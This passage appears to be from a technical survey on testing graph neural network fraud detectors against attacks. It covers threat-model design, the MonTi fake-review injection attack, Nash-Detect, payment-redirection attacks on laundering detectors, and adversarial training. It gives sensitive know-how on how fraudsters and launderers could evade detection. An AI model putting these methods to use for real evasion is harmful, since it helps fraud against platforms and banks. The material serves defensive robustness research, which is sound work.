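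Existing verifiers take a set of fragile edges as input, and a tester can express new reviews in that form. For a budget of three reviews, the tester adds three placeholder nodes, lets $F$ contain every link that touches a placeholder, and sets the other budgets high enough to have no effect. Each existing review can then gain at most three neighbours, one for each new review. These constraints also allow impossible graphs, such as one where a new review links to only half of the month's reviews. A certificate for all the allowed graphs is therefore stricter than necessary, but it covers the three reviews as long as posting them doesn't change the features of existing reviews. The certificate would be hard to compute, because $F$ would contain about 138,000 links on YelpChi and Liu and colleagues warn that their method slows down quickly as $F$ grows.

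### What edits cost and who would notice them

Bojchevski and Günnemann justify the global budget by the effort each change takes the attacker, but their budget counts every link equally. Some links are impossible for the attacker to change. A fraudster can delete their own review but not the reviews around it, and a launderer cannot erase a completed transfer from a bank's records. A setting where the attacker can delete any link, which verifiers handle most easily, therefore describes fraud poorly.

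Timing also rules out some R-T-R links. A fake review posted in March can gain new R-T-R neighbours only until the end of March, because these links connect reviews from the same month. A test that lets the attacker add R-T-R links to a review from two years ago is unrealistic, because the attacker would have to post another review in a month that has already ended.

Features vary just as much in how easily an attacker can change them. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which studies attacks on the confidence scores of GNNs, gives the example of a bank customer who could simulate fake transactions but would find it harder to alter a feature such as age. The length of a username is trivial to change. When Liu and colleagues let only this feature vary, between 1 and 10, they could change the predictions of a mean-aggregated GNN for 29.1% of the Amazon nodes they tested. An attack through the username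 needs no new links, so a test that only changes links would miss it.

Feature ranges have two weaknesses. They let each feature vary independently, although posting more reviews would change both a user's review count and average rating. They also allow fractions, so a verifier may change a prediction by using a username length of 4.5 characters. Before reporting such a case, the tester should check that a whole-number value also changes the prediction.

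An edit the attacker can make may still attract attention. Heijmans and colleagues consider a monitor that counts payment loops between two or three accounts, since money that returns to its sender is a common sign of laundering. They penalize their attack for changing these counts. On synthetic graphs where the attacker redirected 10% of payments, a small penalty made the counts change much less, while the detector's PR-AUC under attack recovered by less than one point. Counting short loops would therefore do little to stop this attacker, although a monitor that tracks other statistics might. The attack can also change predictions for legitimate payments near the redirected ones, and a sudden run of false alerts could prompt a bank to investigate.

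### Worst-case attackers and impossible edits

One reason to assume a powerful attacker is that testers rarely know what real fraudsters can see or do. A certificate that holds for a large set of graphs also holds for every smaller set inside it, so it covers many weaker attackers too. Heijmans and colleagues defend their white-box attacker in this way, as a conservative estimate. Bojchevski and Günnemann add that worst-case analysis is useful even without an adversary, since some links in the data may be wrong.

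The objection is that many of the assumed edits could never happen. Heijmans and colleagues also tested an attacker who could redirect any payment to any account, and they call this setting implausible because the attacker alters payments between accounts it does not control. The number of edits allowed makes the setting even less plausible. On the small, higher-fraud IBM graph, 10% of the payments in the test period is about 86,000, more than 50 times the 1,611 illicit payments in that period. Across four IBM graphs, redirecting 10% of payments at random reduced PR-AUC by 19% to 64%, so much of the damage came from the number of edits rather than from how the attacker chose them.

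The objection applies much more to attacks than to certificates. A certificate that covers both possible and impossible edits still guarantees that the possible ones won't change the prediction. But a successful attack that depends on impossible edits does not show that a fraudster could evade the detector, so the tester should try to reproduce it with real actions before treating it as a vulnerability.

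Leaving out edits that fraudsters can make is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes a detector look more robust than it is. Even a carefully restricted threat model can omit such edits. In their main laundering test, Heijmans and colleagues let the attacker redirect illicit payments among criminal accounts, but not split a payment or change its timing, although they list both among documented evasion tactics.

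### A threat-model form

The YelpChi column below is an example test of a small-scale fraudster. The payment column follows Heijmans and colleagues' main laundering test on the small, higher-fraud IBM graph. It uses one of the budgets they tried and adds checks for side effects.

| | YelpChi reviews | IBM payments |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get one fake review from this month labelled legitimate | Get illicit payments ranked as less suspicious |
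| Attacker | One person who can open new accounts | Launderers using every account that sends or receives an illicit payment |
| Stage | Evasion | Evasion |
| Knowledge | Public reviews and a surrogate model | The detector's weights, the full graph and all labels |
| Permitted actions | Post reviews this month from new accounts, for any business and with any rating | Redirect an illicit payment to another criminal account |
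| Budget | 3 reviews | 161 payments, 10% of the illicit payments in the test period |
| Link changes per action | Every R-T-R and R-S-R link that the dataset's rules create | One payment moves from its old receiver to a new one |
| Features | New reviews vary within the ranges seen in real reviews; existing reviews stay fixed | Amounts, times and other payment details stay fixed |
| Side effects to check | A burst of reviews for one business | Changes in payment loops; new alerts on legitimate payments |
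| Measure | Share of targeted fake reviews that the detector newly passes | Fall in PR-AUC |
| Not covered | Poisoning, framing honest users, editing or deleting reviews | Poisoning, splitting payments, recruiting new accounts, changing amounts or times |

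## Attacking detectors on review graphs

The most direct way to measure a detector's robustness is to attack it. A tester trains the detector, searches for permitted changes that make it miss fraud, and counts how often the search succeeds.

### The attack-testing procedure

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, reran seven attacks on six general-purpose graphs, such as citation networks, in more than 453,000 experiments. They found that the choice of target nodes and the training of the attacked model strongly affect how well an attack appears to work. None of their graphs contains fraud, but their procedure for an evasion test suits a fraud detector too:

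1. Split the labelled nodes at random into training, validation and test sets, and tune the detector on the unaltered graph, as a platform would before deploying it.
2. Choose targets among the test nodes that the detector classifies correctly.
3. Search for harmful changes to each target within the budget, using a surrogate if the attacker does not know the detector's weights.
4. Run the detector on the altered graph and record whether the prediction changes.
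5. Repeat with other splits and training runs, and report the average and the spread. Ngo and colleagues used five splits with three runs each.

Many papers choose 40 target nodes: the ten that the model classifies most confidently, the ten it classifies least confidently, and 20 at random. Ngo and colleagues warn that this can leave out nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack, and so make attacks look stronger than they are. They add the ten nodes with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest, and reduce the random targets to ten. In a fraud test where the attacker wants to hide, all the targets should be fraud nodes.

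The test also needs a control that makes the same number of permitted changes at random. If random changes do almost as much damage as the attack, the detector is sensitive to noise in general and the search has added little. Random redirection alone did considerable damage in Heijmans and colleagues' payment tests. Ngo and colleagues used a slightly more sophisticated control that picks links using the nodes' degrees and features, without a surrogate. On the citation graph Cora, with one link changed per target, this control made GCN, a standard GNN, misclassify 13% of the targets, compared with 32% for the best attack. Against GNNGuard, a GNN with a built-in defence, the control reached 6% and the best attacks 8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

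### MonTi and the fraud gang

Choi and colleagues designed the attack MonTi for a gang that wants to hide all its fraud nodes at once by injecting new nodes. Earlier injection attacks targeted single nodes or randomly grouped ones, and their developers had tested them on general-purpose GNNs rather than ones designed to detect fraud. Choi and colleagues tested MonTi on YelpChi, on a graph of news articles called GossipCop-S, and on LifeIns, a graph of medical insurance claims from an unnamed company.

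| | YelpChi | GossipCop-S | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 45,900 reviews | 16,488 articles | 122,792 claims |
| Fraud nodes | 6,656 | 3,898 | 1,264 |
| Basis for grouping fraud nodes into a gang | Same user, or same business and month | Tweeted by the same user | Relations defined by insurance experts |
| Gangs | 1,435 | 2,438 | 380 |
| Average size of a test gang | 4.9 | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Average number of injected nodes | 25 | 52 | 19 |
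| Average number of new links | 2,120 | 2,356 | 130 |

The gangs on the two public graphs are guesses based on metadata. Two fake reviews of one restaurant in the same month could come from its owner and a competitor. The budgets are also generous, since a YelpChi gang posts roughly five new reviews for every old one it wants to hide.

A gang's budget depends on $S$, the number of its fraud nodes plus their direct neighbours. The attacker may add $N$ nodes and $M$ links, where

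$$N = \max\left(\left\lfloor \rho \min(S, \bar{S}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rfloor, 1\right), \qquad M = N \cdot \max\left(\left\lfloor \min(d_T, \xi \bar{d}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rfloor, 1\right)$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the average of $S$ over all gangs, $d_T$ is the average number of links per gang node, and $\bar{d}$ is the same average for the whole graph. On YelpChi, $\rho$ is 0.05 and $\xi$ is 0.5. A gang with $S = 400$ can therefore add 20 reviews. The average YelpChi review has 168 links, so the gang gets at most 84 links per new review, or 1,680 in all.

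The attacker sees the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, so MonTi trains against a surrogate. For a gang $T$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max\left(s_t^{\text{fraud}} - s_t^{\text{benign}},\; 0\right)$$

where the two scores are the surrogate's outputs for node $t$ on the altered graph. A node stops contributing once its benign score catches up with its fraud score. Suppose that the fraud score exceeds the benign score by 0.4 for one member and 0.1 for another, and falls 0.3 short for a third. The loss is then (0.4 + 0.1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. Disguising the third member further would not reduce it, so the search concentrates on the two that the surrogate still flags.

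### Choosing features and links together

MonTi is a neural network that trains on one set of gangs and then produces attacks for gangs it has not seen. For each gang, it selects up to 128 nodes within two links of the members as candidate neighbours for the new nodes. It encodes each member and candidate as a vector computed from the node's features, its number of links and the surrogate's internal representation. The new nodes start as random vectors.

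A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then updates all these vectors together, so each new node's vector depends on the gang, its surroundings and the other new nodes. MonTi derives the new nodes' features and links from the updated vectors, keeping each continuous feature within the range found in the original graph. For the links, it scores every possible pair of a new node and another node by the similarity of their vectors.

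Choosing features and links together makes sense because a link's effect depends on the features that pass along it. The rival attacks choose one before the other. They also give every new node the same number of links, whereas MonTi gives each new node one link to a gang member and then assigns the rest to whichever pairs of nodes score highest. With three new nodes and nine links, one node could receive seven links and the others one each. This flexibility mattered little on GossipCop-S, where forcing an equal split reduced the share of hidden fraud by only 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

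### Results by detector and attack

Choi and colleagues compared MonTi with four earlier injection attacks. The table shows what percentage of the fraud nodes in the test gangs each detector classified as benign. GCN was the surrogate throughout. A dash means the attack ran out of memory or did not finish within five days.

| Graph and detector | No attack | TDGIA | Cluster Attack | G-NIA | G²A2C | MonTi |
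|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi, CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 30.1 | 30.0 | 34.8 | – | 55.6 |
| YelpChi, PC-GNN | 59.1 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 63.6 | – | 94.2 |
| YelpChi, GAGA | 28.0 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 28.8 | – | 29.6 |
| GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 55.2 | 57.1 | 60.7 | – | 88.4 |
| GossipCop-S, PC-GNN | 55.6 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 66.3 | – | 89.4 |
| GossipCop-S, GAGA | 21.7 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 25.8 | – | 41.3 |
| LifeIns, CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 18.3 | – | 15.9 | 17.2 | 18.6 |
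| LifeIns, PC-GNN | 16.2 | 18.3 | – | 16.3 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| LifeIns, GAGA | 15.7 | 23.4 | – | 17.1 | – | 27.3 |

PC-GNN, which selects neighbours by a learned distance, missed 59% of the YelpChi gang reviews before any attack (first column). Unlike the rates from Ngo and colleagues' procedure, these rates include nodes that the detector already got wrong. The fairer figure is therefore the share of previously caught fraud that the attack hid. On YelpChi, MonTi hid a net 86% of the fraud caught by PC-GNN, 37% of that caught by CARE-GNN and 2% of that caught by GAGA.

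GAGA sorts a node's neighbours into known fraud, known benign and unlabelled before it combines their features. Injected nodes have no label, so they fall into the unlabelled group, and Choi and colleagues attribute GAGA's resistance to this. GAGA also had the highest AUC of the six detectors they tested on the unaltered YelpChi graph, at 0.90, so its robustness did not come with weaker performance in the absence of an attack.

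General-purpose GNNs did worse. When the surrogate was the same type as the detector, MonTi raised the miss rate of GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, from 35% to 93% on YelpChi and from 17% to 100% on LifeIns. MonTi was the strongest attack in 25 of the 27 combinations of graph, detector and surrogate.

To test how much of MonTi's effect comes from its search, Choi and colleagues replaced parts of the attack with random choices on GossipCop-S. With learned features but random links, the attack still achieved 75% to 80% of the full increase in missed fraud. With learned links but features copied from random articles, it achieved 74% of the increase against CARE-GNN, 65% against PC-GNN and only 18% against GAGA. Against GAGA, the new articles' features therefore mattered much more than their links.

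The comparison lacks a version with both parts random, so the damage from merely adding about 50 articles is unknown. A fully random control exists only for attacks on single nodes in two graphs without fraud. On one, a network of Amazon products, adding one random node with one link raised misclassification from 20% to 25%, while MonTi raised it to 96% with the same budget.

MonTi also limits its changes only by a budget, with no added penalty for conspicuous ones. Whether a platform would notice them depends on the graph. In *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), a method for spotting attacked nodes reached AUCs of only 0.74 to 0.79 against three of four attacks on YelpChi's R-T-R links, compared with 0.96 or more on three other graphs. One likely reason is that fraudulent reviews in the YelpChi graph fit their surroundings slightly better than honest ones do.

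### Gang size

Choi and colleagues also split the GossipCop-S gangs by $S$. The table shows the percentage of missed fraud before and after MonTi's attack.

| Gang nodes plus direct neighbours | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 48.0 → 58.7 | 54.5 → 61.6 | 16.4 → 28.0 |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3 → 83.4 | 58.4 → 86.4 | 11.6 → 28.0 |
| More than 1,000 | 55.0 → 98.7 | 61.4 → 98.2 | 28.7 → 56.1 |

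Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are the greater threat, but the budget also grows with $S$. Under their formula, every gang in the first row may inject exactly one article, while those in the last row may inject at least 50. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of a gang's size from that of a larger budget. $S$ also consists largely of neighbours, who may have nothing to do with the gang. A cleaner test would give gangs of different sizes the same number of new nodes per member.

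The gangs also overlap. Their sizes add up to more than 20,000, but there are only 3,898 fake articles, so the average fake article belongs to at least five gangs. Since the main results weight each gang by its size, articles that many users tweeted are counted repeatedly.

### Nash-Detect and the attacker's profit

MonTi's score treats every missed review alike, although a fake review from a respected account can do far more for a restaurant than one from an account opened yesterday. An earlier project made this difference central. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, scored attackers by how much the surviving fake reviews promoted a business. They took their revenue formula from marketing research on Yelp:

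$$f(v) = 1 + 0.035\,(\bar{r}_v - \bar{r}) + 0.036\,\bar{r}_v^{\,\text{elite}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_v$ is the average rating of business $v$, $\bar{r}$ is the average over all reviews, and $\bar{r}_v^{\,\text{elite}}$ is the average rating from "elite" reviewers, whose reviews Yelp shows more prominently. The attack's practical effect is the change in $f(v)$ after moderators remove the fakes they find.

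Suppose a fake review raises a restaurant's overall average by 0.1 stars. It adds 0.0035 to the formula's result if an ordinary account posts it. If an elite account posts it and it also raises the elite average by 0.5 stars, it adds another 0.018, which makes it about six times as valuable. Recall, the share of fraud that a detector catches, weights both reviews equally.

For the experiments on YelpChi, the researchers removed the accounts labelled as spammers, along with their reviews, and added 450 fake five-star reviews for 30 businesses. They knew which reviews they had planted, which avoids the problem that Yelp's filter may have mislabelled some. The data did not record elite status, so they counted accounts with more than ten reviews as elite. Simulated moderators then checked the 1% of reviews that the detector ranked most suspicious.

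Ranking by suspicion alone can let obvious fakes from new accounts fill the moderators' quota while a few influential ones get through. For most of the five detectors in the study, the practical effect barely fell as recall rose from 0 to 0.8. Attacks from new accounts achieved a practical effect of at most 0.59 across the 30 businesses, while attacks from elite accounts reached about 4.9 against four of the detectors. The fifth, Fraudar, which searches for unusually dense groups of accounts and businesses, held one elite attack to 1.4 but let others reach 4.9. An attacker who knew that the platform used Fraudar could therefore choose another strategy.

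These totals call for caution because an effect of 4.9 is about 0.16 per business, but raising both of a business's averages by a full star adds only 0.07. Much of the measured promotion may therefore come from businesses with no earlier elite reviews, if the calculation starts their elite average at zero.

### Training both sides

Because no single detector stopped every strategy, Dou, Ma and colleagues trained a combination of detectors, called Nash-Detect, against an attacker who also adapts:

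$$\min_{q}\, \max_{p}\, \sum_{v} \max\{0,\; \text{PE}(v; p, q)\}$$

PE is the practical effect, $p$ gives the attacker's probabilities of using each of five attack strategies, and $q$ gives the weights of the five detectors in a combined suspicion score. In each of 50 rounds, the attacker draws a strategy for every business and posts the fake reviews, and the moderators remove those they find. The attacker then shifts probability towards the strategies that gained the most promotion. The combined detector adjusts its weights to catch the fakes it missed, counting each one in proportion to the promotion it caused. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

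In later trials with new attacking accounts, Nash-Detect allowed less promotion on average than any single detector on YelpChi and on a larger set of New York reviews. Fraudar did better on a third dataset, YelpZip, because more of the test accounts there had over 100 reviews, and these accounts formed the dense groups that Fraudar detects. Nash-Detect's robustness therefore depends on the accounts and strategies used in training, and a sixth strategy could still defeat it. None of its five detectors is a GNN.

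The revenue score also has no penalty for false alarms, because it assumes that moderators never delete an honest review. It ignores the time an attacker needs to build an elite account. A platform that adopted the score would need to account for both.

Later attacks on graph detectors have mostly gone back to counting the detector's errors, but they still include economic considerations in the attacker's budget. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Ninyim, 2026) sets separate costs for adding and removing each type of link. In its cheap scenario for YelpChi, adding an R-T-R or R-S-R link costs 1, and adding an R-U-R link costs 2 because it requires an account with a history. The paper assumes these costs rather than estimating them from a platform, and it measures damage as a fall in AUC rather than a gain in revenue.

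With a budget of 2 for each fraudulent review, the AUC of R-GCN, a GNN with separate weights for each link type, fell from 0.915 to 0.043, so the attacked fakes ranked as less suspicious than almost every honest review. A network that ignored the links kept its AUC of 0.836. One reason R-GCN's AUC fell so far is that 82% of fraudulent reviews have no R-U-R neighbour, so a single new link supplies the entire average for that link type. Dongmo and Ninyim also tested whole actions, such as moving a review to another account and rebuilding all its links, and the results supported the same conclusions.

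### Failed searches

PC-GNN's miss rate on YelpChi was slightly lower under TDGIA than without an attack, but MonTi raised it to 94% within the same budget. A failed attack may reflect a weak search rather than a robust detector, so it is informative about robustness only when the same search has broken comparable models.

Even a strong attack can do much less damage than the worst case. Dongmo and Ninyim ran a set of established attacks with full knowledge of the detector, then added a slower search that computes the exact effect of each candidate change before choosing the next. The slower search lowered the AUC of ordinarily trained models by a further 0.108 at the median. For boosted decision trees that use neighbour averages on YelpChi, it lowered the AUC under attack from 0.66 to 0.44. Trying every combination within a small pool of changes improved on the slower search for half of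 the targets they sampled.

They also calculated that no permitted attack could push the trees' AUC below 0.07. The true worst case lies between 0.07 and 0.44, and finding it would require a proof that covers every permitted change.

### Misleading surrogates

A surrogate of the same type as the detector should give the attacker better guidance than a cruder model. MonTi's results on YelpChi contradict this for two of the three fraud detectors:

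| Detector | Missed without attack (%) | Missed with same-type surrogate (%) | Missed with GCN surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 31.9 | 55.6 |
| PC-GNN | 59.1 | 69.9 | 94.2 |
| GAGA | 28.0 | 37.7 | 29.6 |

Attacking CARE-GNN through another CARE-GNN produced a rise of only two points, which might have led a tester to call the detector robust. Using GCN as the surrogate produced a rise of 26 points, even though GCN itself barely detects fraud on YelpChi, with an AUC of 0.58. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN both discard some neighbours outright, which may give a gradient-based search too little gradient information. Against GAGA, the more similar surrogate produced the stronger attack.

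An attack that succeeds on one model can also have little effect on another. On LifeIns, MonTi with a GCN surrogate made a separately trained GCN miss 99% of the gangs' claims, but CARE-GNN missed only 19%. It therefore makes sense to try several surrogates, report the detector's worst result, and also attack the detector directly if its weights are available.

The surrogates in these tests also had an advantage that an outsider might lack, because Choi and colleagues trained them on the same data as the detector. When the surrogate and detector were of the same type, they differed only in their random starting points. Fraudsters who have to guess the labels from the reviews that a platform removes may train a poorer surrogate.

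### Errors hidden by pooled accuracy

Suppose a test set has 1,000 reviews, of which 145 are fake, and the detector catches 100 fakes and wrongly flags 100 honest reviews. Its accuracy is 85.5%. One attack hides 50 of the caught fakes, and another gets 50 more honest reviews flagged. Accuracy falls to 80.5% in both cases, although the first attack halves the number of fakes caught and the second leaves it unchanged.

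A successful attack can be almost invisible in accuracy pooled over all reviews, so a platform that monitors only overall accuracy would miss it. An average YelpChi test gang has about five reviews in a test set of some 18,000, so hiding all of them lowers accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points. MonTi also has little effect on other reviews, with PC-GNN's error rate on reviews outside the gang moving from 17.16% to 17.13% under attack.

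AUC is more informative, but it averages over every possible threshold, while a platform uses only one. A useful test therefore gives the share of fraud caught and the share of honest users flagged, before and after the attack, at the threshold the platform would use.

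## Attacking and retraining detectors on transaction graphs

Payment graphs differ from review graphs in two ways that matter to an attacker. A pair of accounts may exchange dozens of payments, each a separate link with its own amount, currency and time. The detector also often has to label the payments instead of the accounts, so it both classifies links and uses them as evidence.

Heijmans and colleagues developed the first gradient-based attack on GNNs that keep every payment separate, then retrained the detectors to withstand it. Other researchers have attacked detectors on Ethereum, where attackers can take different actions.

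### What a launderer can rearrange

*Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* (Heijmans, 2026), the master's thesis that preceded the joint study, models an attacker who redirects payments, since a launderer cannot erase settled ones. Each redirected payment keeps its sender, amount and time but goes to a different receiver. In practice, the launderer would route future transfers differently.

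The routes matter because laundering tends to produce recognisable patterns. In smurfing, a launderer splits a large sum into many small transfers to different accounts, so that each stays below the regulatory reporting threshold. Layering spreads money across intermediaries and gathers it again at one destination. Round-tripping sends it through a chain of accounts and back to its origin. A detector that merges repeated payments into one link loses part of this evidence, because ten transfers between two accounts then look the same as one.

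### One column per payment

Most attacks on graph links search the adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every account and a 1 wherever two accounts are linked. Two payments from account A to account B share one entry, so these attacks cannot redirect just one of them.

Heijmans and colleagues use an incidence matrix instead, with a row for every account and a column for every payment. Each column has −1 at the sender and 1 at the receiver. In this example, A pays B twice and B pays C once:

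| Account | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 | Payment 2 during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last column shows how the search makes payment 2 adjustable. The search gives the payment a 40% chance of being redirected. A redirected payment has a 75% chance of going to C and a 25% chance of going to D. B therefore keeps 0.6 of the payment, C receives 0.3, and D receives 0.1.

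To use these fractions, the detector's calculations have to run through the matrix. Let $\mathbf{B}_{\text{src}}$ mark each payment's sender and $\mathbf{B}_{\text{dst}}$ its receiver, $\mathbf{H}$ hold the accounts' vectors, and $\mathbf{Z}$ hold the payments' vectors. In Multi-GIN, the main GNN in the study, the messages and their sums at the receiving accounts are

$$\mathbf{M} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{B}_{\text{src}}^{\top}\mathbf{H} + \mathbf{Z}\right), \qquad \text{incoming} = \mathbf{B}_{\text{dst}}\,\mathbf{M}$$

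The first product looks up the sender of each payment, and the second adds each message to its receiver's total. During the search, D receives a tenth of payment 2's message. A small shift in that fraction causes a small change in the detector's output, so the attacker can calculate which shifts do the most harm. Multi-GIN also passes messages backwards, from receiver to sender, and updates each payment's vector from the accounts at both ends.

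### Searching for harmful redirections

The attack has four steps:

1. Give every payment a probability of redirection and every possible new receiver a score.
2. Run the detector on the fractional matrix and adjust the probabilities and scores in the direction that increases its errors.
3. Reduce the probabilities where necessary, so that the expected number of redirected payments stays within the budget. Repeat from step 2.
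4. Draw complete sets of redirections from the final probabilities, run the detector on each resulting graph, and keep the one with the lowest PR-AUC. Heijmans and colleagues drew 25 sets on synthetic pattern graphs and 50 on laundering data.

Scoring every account as a possible receiver of every payment in the small, higher-fraud IBM graph would mean computing about 2.6 trillion scores. The attack therefore uses projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a limited block of payments and receivers at a time. Once at least half of the payments in the block have a nonzero probability, it swaps the half with the lowest probabilities for newly sampled payments.

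If the attacker can redirect only illicit payments among criminal accounts, the problem shrinks to 1,611 test payments and 6,357 accounts, or about 10 million scores. These fit in one block, so the search considers every permitted redirection, but it can still miss the most harmful combination of redirections.

### The penalty for changing payment loops

To calculate the penalty, Heijmans and colleagues count the short payment loops before and after the attack. The product $\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{B}_{\text{src}}\mathbf{B}_{\text{dst}}^{\top}$ counts the payments from each account to each other account. After capping these counts at one, so that repeated payments do not create extra loops, the number of loops through $c$ accounts is

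$$T_c = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathbf{A}^c\right)$$

The trace, written Tr, adds up the ways to leave an account and return to it in $c$ payments. It counts each loop once from every account on it, hence the division by $c$. For four or more payments it would also count money going back and forth between the same two accounts, so the penalty covers only loops of two and three:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{1}{2n}\left[(T_2 - T_2')^2 + (T_3 - T_3')^2\right]$$

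Here $n$ is the number of accounts and $T_c'$ is the count after the attack. During the search, a smooth function replaces the cap so that gradients still work. With a weight of 0.05, the penalty left the attack almost as strong. Larger weights weakened the attack and made the counts only marginally more accurate.

Because the penalty compares totals, an attack that breaks one loop and creates another elsewhere is not penalized. A monitor that follows individual accounts could detect the change.

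### Synthetic laundering patterns

Heijmans and colleagues first tested the attack on synthetic graphs with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. Multi-GIN had to identify which accounts fitted each of 11 patterns, such as having many incoming payments or belonging to a loop of five accounts. The researchers generated separate graphs for training, validation and testing, and combined three trained models with three runs of the attack.

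The macro PR-AUC, which averages the 11 patterns with equal weight, fell from 99% to 80% when the attacker redirected 10% of the payments. Redirecting the same number of payments at random lowered it less on average. The difference was largest for long loops, and PR-AUC for loops of five and six accounts fell from nearly 100% to below 60%.

The average understates the damage to the patterns that the attack can affect. Redirection doesn't change how many payments an account sends and barely changes how many different accounts it pays. If the detector still scores close to 100% on the two patterns based on these counts, it averages about 76% on the other nine.

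On the other hand, some of the measured fall may not reflect mistakes by the detector, because the attack formula compares predictions on the altered graph with the original labels. If a redirected payment breaks the only five-account loop that an account belongs to, a detector that stops reporting the loop is correct, but the formula counts this as an error. Recomputing the pattern labels after the attack resolves this. The laundering data do not have this problem, because a redirected illicit payment is still illicit.

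### Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training exposes a detector to attacks while it is still learning. It looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the error low even on the worst graph within the attacker's budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G,\Delta)}\;\mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G}),\, \mathbf{y}\right)$$

$\mathcal{B}(G,\Delta)$ contains every graph that the attacker can reach by redirecting at most $\Delta$ payments, and $\mathbf{y}$ holds the true labels. Finding the worst graph exactly is impractical, so Heijmans and colleagues approximate it with PR-BCD. On the laundering data, the procedure was as follows:

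1. Start with a detector that has completed ordinary training.
2. Attack the training graph, redirecting a fixed share of its illicit payments to do as much damage as possible to the current detector.
3. Train the detector on the altered graph with the true labels.
4. Attack the validation graph in the same way and record the detector's PR-AUC.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 20 rounds, then keep the version with the highest PR-AUC on the attacked validation graph.

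Each round needs a new attack because the detector may have learned to resist the previous one. To save time, the training attacks used at most 30 search steps and 20 sampled sets of redirections, compared with 100 steps and 50 sets in the final test.

The table shows macro PR-AUC (%) on the synthetic pattern graphs when the attacker redirected 10% of payments. The training and test attacks either both used the loop penalty or both omitted it.

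| Payments redirected during training | With loop penalty | Without loop penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 80.4 | 79.5 |
| 0.5% | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| 1% | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| 2% | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| 5% | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| 10% | 87.8 | 88.7 |

Even the smallest training budget gave most of the benefit, and PR-AUC without an attack stayed near 99%. The second column shows that the defence also worked when no loop penalty restricted the attacker. However, adversarial training recovered only about 8 of the 19 points lost with the penalty and 9 without it, so more than half of the damage remained.

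### Results on the laundering data

On the IBM data, the attacker could redirect only illicit payments, and only among criminal accounts. Heijmans and colleagues tested the two small IBM graphs, which differ in fraud rate, and left out the loop penalty. They varied the attacker's budget from 1% to 50% of the illicit payments in the test period.

The attack reduced Multi-GIN's PR-AUC by up to a fifth in relative terms, so a score of 0.60 could drop to 0.48. When the attacker redirected at most 5% of the illicit payments, the score fell by less than 5% on both graphs. Random redirection under the same restrictions did much less damage at large budgets, so the attacker gains by choosing routes carefully.

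Many of the redirected payments may have escaped detection even at small budgets, where PR-AUC fell only slightly. On the higher-fraud graph, a 5% budget is about 80 payments. If those payments had average ranks and the attack pushed all of them to the bottom of the list, PR-AUC would fall by only about 5%, because the other 95% would still rank about as high as before. At a budget of 50%, the same reasoning suggests that many redirected payments stayed detectable, since hiding them all would cut PR-AUC by about half. Reporting recall separately for redirected and unchanged payments would show how many of each the detector caught.

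Redirecting half of the illicit payments lowered the PR-AUC of a second GNN, Multi-PNA, by about 3% on the higher-fraud graph and 24% on the lower-fraud one. A tester who used only the higher-fraud graph might have concluded that Multi-PNA was robust.

Adversarial training worked better here than on the synthetic patterns. After training against attacks with a budget of 20%, meaning that they redirected 20% of illicit payments, Multi-GIN lost no more PR-AUC at a budget of 50% than at 20%. Its loss was similar to that of the undefended model under random redirection. The training budget also mattered more than on the synthetic patterns: on the higher-fraud graph, a model trained at 10% lost more than the one trained at 20% at every budget tested. Adversarial training changed PR-AUC without an attack by at most 1.3 percentage points.

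Heijmans and colleagues also trained detectors against the less realistic attacker, who could redirect any payment to any account. This made the detectors more robust to large attacks but lowered their PR-AUC without an attack by 2.0 to 6.5 points, a larger drop than training against the more realistic attacker caused. On two of the four IBM graphs, the retrained detector did worse than the original until the attacker redirected more than 2% of all payments. A bank that trains its detector against impossible attacks may therefore catch less laundering in normal use.

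### Limits of the laundering tests

The laundering results for Multi-GIN come from one trained model per dataset and training method. The reported spread covers three runs of the attack, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the same detector were trained again. Both laundering graphs come from the same family of simulated data.

The defended model starts from the ordinary one and is trained for up to 20 more rounds. A control with the same extra training on unaltered payments would show how much of the improvement comes from the attacks. The final test also uses the same type of search as the training, which favours the defence. A different search might find weaknesses that PR-BCD misses, as happened with review detectors in Dongmo and Ninyim's experiments.

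The attacker is unrealistically powerful in that it knows the detector's weights and every label, and it coordinates thousands of accounts that may belong to unrelated schemes. But it cannot recruit money mules with clean histories, so it cannot surround its payments with new, innocent-looking accounts. It also cannot change the payments' amounts or times, though Heijmans and colleagues suggest that future work alter these together with the routes.

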